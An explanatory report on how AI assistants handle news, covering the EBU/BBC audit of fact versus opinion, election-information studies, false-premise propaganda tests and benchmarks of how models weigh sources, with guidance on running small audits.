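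Members of both parties tended to make mistakes that favoured their own side. Eighty-nine percent of Democrats but only 63 percent of Republicans correctly classified as factual the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States. Thirty-seven percent of Democrats and 17 percent of Republicans wrongly classified as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential" to the economy. In a separate part of the survey, Pew attributed statements to the New York Times, Fox News or USA Today, which made no difference to how members of either party classified the opinions.

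These percentages suggest that many readers would not notice if an assistant dropped the words that mark an opinion, especially one they share. A link to a news outlet would probably not alert them either. The percentages are not comparable with F1 scores, because Pew used a handful of chosen statements and a different definition.

### The broadcasters' audit

The largest test of how assistants handle opinion in full answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, using default settings. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

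Every broadcaster asked the same 30 questions, which ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The organizers chose them from real audience searches and did not try to provoke errors. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. For each of five criteria, they reported no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answered "don't know". A significant issue was one that could materially mislead a reader.

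| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with significant issues | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% | 14% to 51% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotations are right | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information and the relevant perspectives | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Opinion against fact | Whether it is clear what is fact and what is someone's opinion | 6% | 1% to 17% |
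| Editorialization | Whether the assistant adds a judgement that seems to come from the broadcaster | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| Any of these | | 45% | 26% to 67% |

(The figure for editorialization covers only the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content.)

The 20 percent figure for accuracy is a better guide than the overall 45 percent to how often these assistants got the news seriously wrong. The 45 percent also includes answers that the journalists marked down for having no links, even if everything in them was true. The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content 45%* (2025), counts every significant issue as a misrepresentation of the news. Gemini gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers and had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls from 45 to about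 34 percent and the sourcing figure from 31 to 18 percent.

The 6 percent for opinion, by contrast, probably understates the problem. It counts only the 176 answers with the more serious failures. The journalists found a lesser problem of the same kind in another 474, so about a quarter of all answers blurred fact and opinion to some degree. The percentage is also based on all answers, including those to questions that hardly call for opinions, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The failure rate must have been higher among answers that had an opinion to report.

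How often answers go wrong depends heavily on the question. Journalists found significant issues, not counting sourcing, in 9 percent of answers about the World Cup, 38 percent of answers to "Is climate change getting better?", 40 percent of answers about Orbán and 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The EBU says the hardest topics include fast-moving stories, intricate timelines and subjects that require carefully separating fact from opinion.

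The context criterion covers what an answer leaves out, including opposing opinions. Copilot had significant issues with context in 23 percent of its answers, compared with about 10 percent for each of the others. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's short answers. In one case, Copilot used an article about a radio debate on Chinese exports but gave only one of the two opposing views.

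Missing context can make a correct number misleading. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11 percent. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, so the 25 were 86 percent of the events studied.

### How opinions turn into facts

When Czech Radio asked Copilot "What does NATO do?", the answer included the claim that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The line came from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra, but Copilot presented it as fact. The answer also included the claim that membership "is considered an effective defense", without identifying who holds that view. Under the CheckThat! rules, Vondra's words are objective when quoted in an interview but subjective when Copilot repeats them without attribution. Starting the sentence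 with "Vondra argues that" would have avoided the problem.

Attribution would have solved only part of the problem in the second case. When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was charging the equivalent of what its trading partners charge, taking subsidies, taxes and regulations into account. Radio-Canada's journalist noted that this was the White House's explanation and that several economists had refuted it.

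The EBU classifies this case as opinion, but how officials arrived at a tariff is a factual question that evidence can settle. Adding "the White House says" would have shown readers whose account it was, but not that it was probably wrong. A good answer would also have included the economists' objection. Someone who checks only for missing attributions would not notice that the objection was left out.

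Gemini's answer to "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" named a source but was still misleading. It quoted a lewd joke from "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical segment on Radio France, as though it were testimony, and didn't indicate that the segment was comedy. Gemini also altered the quotation, and its link led to an unrelated Telegraph video. Perplexity made a similar mistake when it used a satirical column to explain why people hate Tesla. Satire often has the same grammar as reporting, so a model has to recognize the kind of text to present it properly.

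Assistants also attributed opinions to broadcasters that had not expressed them. Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" accuse Orbán of undermining democratic institutions, although SVT had only reported on the criticism. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of the Los Angeles fires, although the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made the salute.

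In other answers, the assistant gave its own opinion. ChatGPT said that Trump had used "simplistic, even flawed" methods to set tariffs, and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The criticism may be fair, but a reader would think it came from RTBF.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) names these failures separately, which helps because they need different corrections. If an answer states someone's opinion as fact or credits it to the wrong person, it should name whoever expressed it. If the judgement is the assistant's own, the assistant should say so or leave it out. The toolkit treats satire cited for a factual claim as a sourcing problem, and the usual correction is to find another source.

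### Reasons for caution about the audit

The journalists were rating how assistants treated their own employers' work. The EBU and its members want regulators to act against AI companies, and CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI. Their journalists are well qualified to spot a distorted quotation, but they might judge an error involving their own broadcaster more harshly than an outsider would. Hiding the assistants' names kept them from favouring one company over another, but it could not correct for any bias they shared against all four.

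To limit such bias, the organizers gave the journalists definitions and worked examples, and project teams then checked that there was clear evidence for each significant issue. This check should have removed some false alarms, but it covered only issues already flagged, so it would not have caught the ones a journalist missed.

Raters in different organizations also seem to have applied different standards. Each set of ratings covered about 120 answers. If the true rate of opinion failures had been the same everywhere, chance alone would have spread the results between roughly 2 and 12 percent, but the highest actual result was 17 percent. Assistants may perform worse in some languages, but the EBU accepts that differences in interpretation probably contributed too, and it warns against ranking countries.

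The wording of the prompts may have caused some of the errors. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely include, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted the blocks for the test. In 54 percent of its answers, Gemini made claims such as "according to Radio France" that its links did not support, and the EBU suspects that it was following the instruction only by naming the broadcaster. The line about SVT and other critics may have had the same cause. Of the 176 significant opinion failures, 107 involved content from the broadcaster doing the rating, so the failure rate might differ for questions without the instruction.

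There is some evidence of improvement. The BBC ran a first round with the same four assistants in December 2024, and it compared those 362 answers with 237 of its own from the second round. Answers with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent. Answers with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12 percent (about 43 of 362) to 3 percent (about 7 of 237), a drop too large to be chance.

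The cause of the drop is less clear. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which makes the improvement more impressive. But the organizers had to finalize the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

### Later evidence and the companies' replies

The models in the audit are now old. ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 when the EBU published the audit in October 2025. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). This suggests that it had no newer figures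 to cite.

Two audits by other groups cover later models but give no separate figure for opinion. In February 2026, Stanford HAI (2026) asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent. The questions were about details such as exact figures, names and places, so a chatbot could answer them all correctly and still present a politician's opinion as fact.

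Results on open questions about politics look much worse. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Any one of these failures counts towards the 90 percent, so the figure depends a good deal on how strictly Forum AI defined bias and poor sourcing. The gap between the two audits is consistent with the broadcasters' experience that assistants do best on plain facts.

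The companies' published replies to the EBU audit do not address opinion. Reuters asked them for comment, and its story in the Deccan Herald repeats their earlier positions. Google says it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft say they are working to reduce hallucinations (false or misleading output). Perplexity advertises 93.9 percent factual accuracy for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters tested its free default. Reducing hallucinations might not have improved the NATO answer, because Vondra did express that view.

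### Running a smaller audit

A newsroom, library or company can measure how often an assistant blurs opinion and fact in its own field. It needs a list of questions its staff actually ask, weighted towards topics where people disagree, because questions with settled answers, such as who won a World Cup, will reveal few cases. Testers should enter each question in a new chat, worded as people would normally type it. They should save the full text, links and date of each answer, then remove the assistant's name before anyone rates it.

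The rater underlines every verdict, prediction and disputed claim in an answer, opens the linked source and notes who makes the claim there. The EBU's toolkit can serve as a coding sheet:

- The answer states someone's opinion or disputed account as fact.
- It credits a view to the wrong person, or to the outlet that reported it.
- It adds a judgement that is in none of its sources.
- It relies on satire or promotional material without identifying it.
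- It leaves out a rival view that a reader would need.

The team should agree beforehand on what counts as a serious failure. The broadcasters' test of whether the problem could materially mislead a reader works well. Two people should rate the first 30 or so answers independently and compare results. If they often disagree, they need to clarify the definitions before continuing, or the final figure will depend mostly on who did the rating.

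Journalists in the EBU audit reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, though checking only the opinions should be quicker. A language model can do a first pass by marking subjective sentences if its prompt includes the rules and some examples, but it should not do the whole job. Even the debating version of GPT-4o-mini missed 28 percent of the subjective sentences in English. A newer model's miss rate is worth measuring on a few dozen answers before anyone relies on it.

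Suppose the team rates 200 answers and finds 12 serious failures, a rate of 6 percent. Another 200 answers from the same assistant would probably give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, estimates the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval is centered on 6.8 percent with a margin of 3.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 10.2 percent.

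If a second assistant fails 20 times in 200, its rate is 10 percent, with an interval from 6.6 to 14.9 percent. The gap between it and the first assistant could easily arise by chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 6 and 10 percent, the team would need about 720 answers from each assistant. The EBU had nearly that many, but the differences it found among the four assistants on opinion could still be due to chance. ChatGPT had the highest rate of significant failures, with 51 in 678 answers (7.5 percent), and Copilot had the lowest, with 40 in 675 (5.9 percent).

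The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Asking 20 questions ten times each produces 200 answers but much less information than asking 200 different questions, because an assistant that mishandles a question once will tend to mishandle it again. A small audit can still identify a bad assistant, since ten failures in 20 answers would be enough evidence for most purposes. But an assistant with no failures in 20 answers could still have a true failure rate of around 15 percent, so an audit of that size cannot establish that an assistant is good.

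## Checking whether a model takes account of time, place and false premises

An answer can attribute every opinion correctly and contain only true sentences but still mislead the person who asked. For example, a warehouse worker who asks about the minimum wage would be misled by California's fast-food wage. A true sentence can be the wrong answer because it is out of date, applies to a different place or depends on who is asking, or because the question assumes something false.

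The EBU audit's 14 percent figure for context problems doesn't separate these causes, which need different remedies. For example, someone who is given an old rule needs to know when the rule applied, while someone whose question rests on a false premise needs to have the premise corrected.

### Old rules given as current ones

Laws keep changing after a language model's training ends. Web search should find the new laws, but it also returns pages from the last election or tax year, which often look just like current ones.

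Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. The first results appeared in October 2026 in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which covers ten weeks. Staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some were simple factual queries and others concerned civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the answers on five criteria:

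- factuality, or whether the claims are accurate;
- transparency, which includes citing good sources, admitting uncertainty and separating fact from opinion;
- timeliness, or whether the information is current;
- consistency, or whether the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings;
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not spreading misinformation on questions that matter to democracy.

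Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or failed to account for changes to a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that such errors matter most when the facts affect people's rights or entitlements.

Asking every day also exposes inconsistency that a single test can miss. A chatbot that is right on Monday may have been wrong on Sunday, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next person will get one too. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found something similar with CitizenQuery-UK, its test of questions about British public services. Every model tested had extremely variable scores and a "long tail" of poor answers, which an average would hide.

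The clearest figures on outdated answers come from American elections. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six free consumer models 15 plain voter questions for each of ten states, with web search switched on, in June 2026. Of the 900 answers in English, 71 percent were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were essentially correct but left out something a voter might need, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were wrong in some other way. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of Election Day as November 4, 2026, which is a day late.

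The models differed a good deal. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past election cycles in 20 percent of its answers, which would account for about half of the outdated answers from all models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time, so the questions could be answered. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies, so the error rates would probably be lower for a random selection of states. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little.

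A study of seven chatbots by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good produced a similar figure in October. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), citing NPR, reports that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

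To check an assistant for this weakness, a reader can pick a rule that changed in the past year or two and look up the date of the change on an official site. The reader then asks about the rule in a new chat on each of several days, without mentioning that it changed. A good answer gives the current rule and the date it took effect. An answer with no date may still be right, but the reader can't tell from the answer alone.

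These checks need repeating because companies change their products without much notice. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that around February 2, 2026, in the middle of a study of election answers, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links. The change seemed more pronounced for election questions than for other topics. By March, many voters no longer saw the kind of summary that a January check would have assessed.

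### One place's rules given as everyone's

Many UK rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. When Full Fact asked about such rules, several models gave one broad answer without the caveats, so a rule from one part of the UK appeared to apply everywhere. Each sentence in such an answer may match a genuine government page, but the answer is still wrong to leave out which part of the UK the rule applies to.

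The model may have the missing information but not use it. A reader can test this by asking the same question in three separate chats, first without naming a place, then naming a place where the rule applies, and then naming one where it doesn't. If the answers for both named places are right but the general answer gives only one rule, the model has the facts, and the reader can avoid the problem by always naming the place. If the answer for either named place is wrong, a more precise question won't help, and the reader will need to check the official source.

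Models can give inadequate answers even when the question names the place. De la Fuente and colleagues named the relevant state in every query, and 29 percent of the English answers still fell short. American election rules can also vary by county, so a link to the right office is useful even when the answer looks complete. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from fall 2025 and winter 2026 and found that the assistants directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

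### Answers that depend on who is asking

In 2025, Which?, a British consumer organization, asked ChatGPT, "Do I need travel insurance?" ChatGPT replied that insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen states, the European countries that share a common border policy. That is true for people who travel on a visa, but UK residents don't need a visa, so the answer was wrong for most of the organization's readers. Copilot made a similar mistake in the same test when it said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed.

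In these cases the answer should change with the person, but the size of the American trade deficit, for example, does not depend on the reader's age or job. In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' answers stay the same when they should. In November 2025 they asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, repeating every request 100 times with a different description of the user each time. They drew the descriptions from a set of invented people that matches the American population in traits such as age, sex, education and occupation.

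To compare the answers, the team used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two answers with vectors u and v is then the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two texts score 1 if their vectors point the same way. Average scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4, with a mean of 0.86 across the models. The table gives the average for some of the topics.

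| Topic | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Changes in housing costs | 0.821 |
| Government policies on collecting personal information | 0.825 |
| Changes in abortion access | 0.839 |
| Causes of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict | 0.841 |
| Safety and effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines | 0.860 |
| Crime rates among illegal immigrants | 0.877 |
| The US trade deficit | 0.925 |

Answers varied most on housing costs, which is not an especially partisan topic, and were second most consistent on the more partisan topic of immigrant crime. Banyas and colleagues suggest that consistency depends more on the available data than on how controversial a topic is. The government publishes the trade deficit every month in a standard form, whereas a model asked about housing can choose among thousands of figures for different regions, periods and kinds of sale. Models differed most on the Israeli–Palestinian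 conflict, with scores from 0.49 to 0.92, but Mistral Medium 3.1, which had the lowest score, returned many empty or invalid replies on that topic.

Models also vary their answers when the user description stays the same, so as a control, the team asked each model about the health effects of genetically modified food 100 times with one description. Twenty of the 25 models were less consistent across different users than with this one user. If the description made no difference, a result that lopsided would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. The team also compared which organizations and other names each answer mentioned. On that measure, only 14 of the 25 models were less consistent across users, which could easily happen by chance. The descriptions therefore seem to have changed emphasis and wording more than the core of what the models said. However, this control covers only one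 topic and one invented person.

Low similarity doesn't always mean that people got different facts. On border security, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler explanations, such as comparing border documents to a library card. This lowered its score, though a teacher might do the same. Qwen3-Max's answers are more worrying. Asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, it opened with facts about enforcement for a group of users with an average age of 39, and with geography for a group with an average age of 21. Even if every fact in both versions were true, the two groups would come away with different impressions.

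Answers may reasonably vary with the person asking, since a renter in Ohio and a homeowner in California may want different facts about housing costs. The test measures how much answers change but not whether they should, so it needs to be paired with a test like the one from Which?, where the right answer depends on the person.

The language of a question also affects the quality of the answer. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked their voter questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71 to 55 percent, and all six models did worse. The law is the same in either language, so no difference in circumstances justifies the gap.

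A reader can use two questions to check whether a model uses personal details where they matter and ignores them elsewhere. The first, such as whether a traveller needs a visa, should have an answer that depends on a personal detail, and the model's answer should change when that detail does. The second, such as what last year's inflation rate was, should have one answer for everybody, and the model's figure should stay the same whatever age, job or politics the person asking mentions. The check works best with memory switched off, because an assistant may otherwise use details from earlier conversations.

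### When the question leaves out a detail

People often leave out the detail that decides the answer, usually because they don't know it matters. An assistant can then guess, cover the main cases, or ask. The answers in Full Fact's benchmark that give a single rule are in effect guesses, whether or not the model detected that a detail was missing. Covering the cases works well when a rule differs between the four nations of the UK, because a line on each is enough. It works badly for a voter registration deadline that differs across 50 US states, where asking "Which state do you vote in?" would save the user a lot of reading.

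Most tests give a model no credit for asking a clarifying question. De la Fuente and colleagues sent each question once, with no follow-up, and graded the reply as complete, incomplete, outdated, inaccurate or a refusal. A reply that asked which county the voter lived in would fit none of these grades well. The team acknowledges that real users add context and ask further questions. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an assistant would ask for a missing detail, or whether its answer would improve once it had one. If developers train models to do well on single-reply tests, those models may learn to guess when a human adviser would ask for more information.

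Readers can fill part of the gap with a small test of their own. The tester writes ten questions that each lack a decisive detail and ten that are complete, mixes them, and notes whether the assistant guesses, answers for each possible case, or asks for more information. The complete questions matter because an assistant that always asks something before answering would get full marks on the incomplete ones but be tiresome to use. If the assistant mostly guesses, the tester can add "Ask me for anything you need to know before you answer" and see whether it stops guessing.

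### Questions that assume something false

In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and outlets aligned with the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. The question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment run with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The question assumes that Ukraine was responsible, and answering with a reason accepts that assumption, so a good reply has to begin by rejecting it.

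The researchers started from 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one like "Did this happen?" and a leading one like "Why did this happen?" In mid-July they put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions in Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their links.

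An answer counted as a debunking if it challenged the false claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was classed as a complete failure, and one that did only some was classed as muddled. On average the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise about the monastery, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign.

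For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the story. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The AI summaries failed more often than either, though they still debunked the stories most of the time overall. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

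The summaries' weaker performance matters because people see them without choosing to consult a chatbot. Google says its version, AI Overviews, has 2.5 billion users a month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

The scoring was also lenient towards chatbots, because an answer with a caution anywhere in the text did not count as a complete failure. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a hurried reader would have seen only the false story, credited to a respectable source. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do little good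 after a long run of disinformation.

Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures offered useful context and links. The objection about rarity is partly right, because 15 hand-picked stories cannot give a failure rate for everyday use, but they are a reasonable test of how these systems respond to someone who already holds a false belief. After NPR shared the failures, Google updated some of its responses and Microsoft's summaries stopped appearing for the failed queries, so a repeat of the experiment would need new questions.

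The election study found a similar pattern. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked 50 leading questions, five for each state, about matters such as voting by noncitizens and tampering with voter rolls. In English, all six models refuted the false claims at high rates, and none affirmed them more than 4 percent of the time, although Muse Spark hedged in 22 percent of its answers and Gemini in 18 percent. The same models fell short on 29 percent of plain questions about how to vote. The two sets of answers were graded differently, but the contrast makes sense because journalists and officials have repeatedly refuted the well-known rumours, while a new deadline may appear on one official page that nobody discusses.

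### Fresh rumours and fake pictures

Full Fact reported much worse results in the same month as NPR. Over five months, its staff asked several models about claims and images they were fact-checking, once before publishing their fact-checks and once after. Full Fact (2026) lists 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as genuine. Three Gemini models and ChatGPT misidentified footage of a London march in September 2025 as footage of a march in May 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok misidentified Spanish football fans as protesters in Albania.

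A count of errors is not a failure rate, so it doesn't contradict NPR's figure of three-quarters. One reason the two tests leave such different impressions is the age of the claims. NPR's stories were up to seven months old, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each. Full Fact first asked before its own article existed, when a web search might have found little except the rumour.

Earlier audits support this explanation. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 chatbots on false claims from June 2025, a month full of breaking news, and counted 40 percent of answers as failures, including refusals to answer. It attributed the failures to accurate reporting appearing later than the falsehoods. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found false claims in 35 percent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year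 earlier.

But outdated information can't explain every error, because some persisted after relevant articles had been published. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said a fake Artemis II image of Earth was real after Full Fact had exposed it. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York after a related article had been published.

The products also differed. NPR's partners typed their questions into the public chatbots, all with web access. Full Fact reached its models through an API, a connection for software developers, which may lack the consumer version's instructions and safeguards. Some of its models were also old. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears repeatedly in the list of errors, but by June 2026 Google's free default was Gemini 3.5 Flash, the version used in the election study.

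Consumer products have made the same kind of mistake, though. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports that Grok told users an AI-generated picture of an injured passenger appeared to be genuine, and that Google Lens described the same image as a still from a BBC report. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok accepted a false caption and also wrongly labelled a real photograph of the fire as AI-made.

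The design of the questions probably accounts for much of the difference. Most of the errors in the August list concern pictures and videos. A question about a monastery contains words that a search engine can look up. With a picture, the model has to work out where and when it was taken, and whether it is real, before it has much to search for. An assistant that rejects false premises in writing may therefore still fail to date a video or spot a fake photograph.

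For written claims, it helps to start with a neutral question, such as "Did this happen?", and to ask why only if the answer is yes. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, also recommends asking the assistant to look at the evidence and sources again after its first reply. In his experience the second answer is usually better, though NPR's experiment didn't measure this. For pictures, searching for the earliest copy of the image and its original caption is a safer start than asking a chatbot whether the image is real.

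### One voting question asked four ways

British voter ID is a convenient test because the rule depends on the date, the nation, the type of election and how a person votes. In May 2026, people voting in person in English council elections had to show photo ID, while those voting in the election for the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, did not.

| Question | What it tests | What a good answer must add |
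|---|---|---|
| "Do I need photo ID to vote in person in a council election in England?" | Time | The requirement began in May 2023, so older pages may say no. The answer should also mention any change due before the next election. |
| "I live in Cardiff. Do I need photo ID to vote in person?" | Place | It depends on the election. Voters there need ID for the UK Parliament but not for the Senedd or the city council. |
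| "I live in Leeds and vote by post. Do I need to show photo ID?" | Who is asking | The polling-station rule doesn't apply to postal votes. Applying for a postal vote involves a separate identity check. |
| "Why did voters have to show photo ID in the 2026 Senedd election?" | False premise | They did not, and the first sentence should make that clear before any explanation of where ID is compulsory. |

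A tester should confirm the current rules with the Electoral Commission before grading the answers, then ask each question on several days, using a new chat each time. A bare "yes" to the first question would be correct, but the reader couldn't tell whether it reflected the current rules or old ones. An answer to the last question that described election fraud would fail even if every sentence were true.

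The shortest version, "Do I need photo ID to vote?", leaves out all the details. A good assistant would either ask where the person lives, which election they mean and how they plan to vote, or cover those cases in a few lines. If it just says yes, someone in Cardiff without a passport or driving licence might not vote in a Senedd election, even though they were entitled to.

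## Testing how a model weighs the sources it is given

A search for the voter ID rule could return the Electoral Commission's current page, a news story from before the rule changed and a forum post that gets it wrong. The model also has whatever it learned about voter ID in training. If these disagree, the model's answer depends on which it gives the most weight.

### When training and supplied material disagree

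Researchers call such a disagreement a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. Supplied material can contradict what the model learned in training, or two supplied documents can contradict each other. Training can also leave a model with inconsistent versions of the same fact, so its answer changes with the wording of the question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) links this inconsistency to facts that change or that people dispute. California's fast-food wage could cause all three kinds of conflict, since the rate has changed and studies of its effect on jobs disagree.

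Neither training nor supplied material should always win. A model that always trusted its training would go on giving the old $16 rate however many official notices it read, while one that always deferred to supplied material would repeat the errors of every page it found. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, show that the better policy depends on how well the model does alone. Suppose it answers correctly with probability G when it has no help, P₊ after a correct suggestion and P₋ after a wrong one. If P₊ is larger than P₋, consulting a source raises accuracy only when the source is right more often than

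r = (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

In a hypothetical example, a model is right 70 percent of the time alone, 95 percent after a correct suggestion and 30 percent after a wrong one. A source would then have to be right more than about 62 percent of the time (0.40/0.65) to be worth consulting. For a weaker model with figures of 10, 80 and 5 percent, the threshold is only about 7 percent. A source that is right half the time would make the weaker model more accurate but the stronger one less accurate.

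Kawada and Kellis saw the same reversal when they gave models arithmetic problems along with a wrong answer close to the right one. When a model almost never solved a problem alone, this hint raised its rate of correct answers from 0.4 to 15.6 percent, perhaps by pointing it to the right range. When a model solved a problem 76 percent of the time alone, the same kind of hint cut the rate to 22 percent, so how much a model should trust a source depends on the question.

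### Whether a site's reliability affects the answer

All else being equal, a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues call this source discernment in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), and most of the 299 American chatbot users they surveyed agreed that chatbots should have it. They used their benchmark, Learn2Discern, to measure it in 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, over about 670,000 trials. Today's leading models are newer than these.

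The sources are 132 real news sites, divided equally across two levels of reliability (high and low) and three levels of popularity. The reliability scores combine ratings from several organizations. In each trial, the model first answers a question that has a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. The researchers multiply the true number by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to make a claim. They then tell the model that one of the sites gave that number as the answer, and ask, "What do you think now?" They pair claims with sites regardless of reliability, so they can measure the effects of the claim and the site separately.

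If P1 is the model's first answer, P2 its second, T the truth and C the claim, then

size of update = |P1 − P2|

improvement I = |P1 − T| − |C − T|

Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the site's reliability. It is 1 if larger updates always go with more reliable sites, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the quantity I, which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer.

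Suppose the truth is 100 and the model first answers 80. A claim of 50 gives I = 20 − 50 = −30, and a claim of 100 gives I = 20 − 0 = 20. A discerning model would move most of the way to 100 but hardly at all towards 50. A model that adopted every claim would move 30 towards the false one and only 20 towards the true one, so a negative truth discernment score can indicate gullibility.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Kept a correct first answer when told a wrong one |
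|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Truth discernment was also low, but it rose in all four of Ashkinaze and colleagues' comparisons of an older model with a newer one. Source discernment rose clearly in only one comparison and fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Better reasoning may help a model spot an implausible number, but judging a site requires knowledge of that site.

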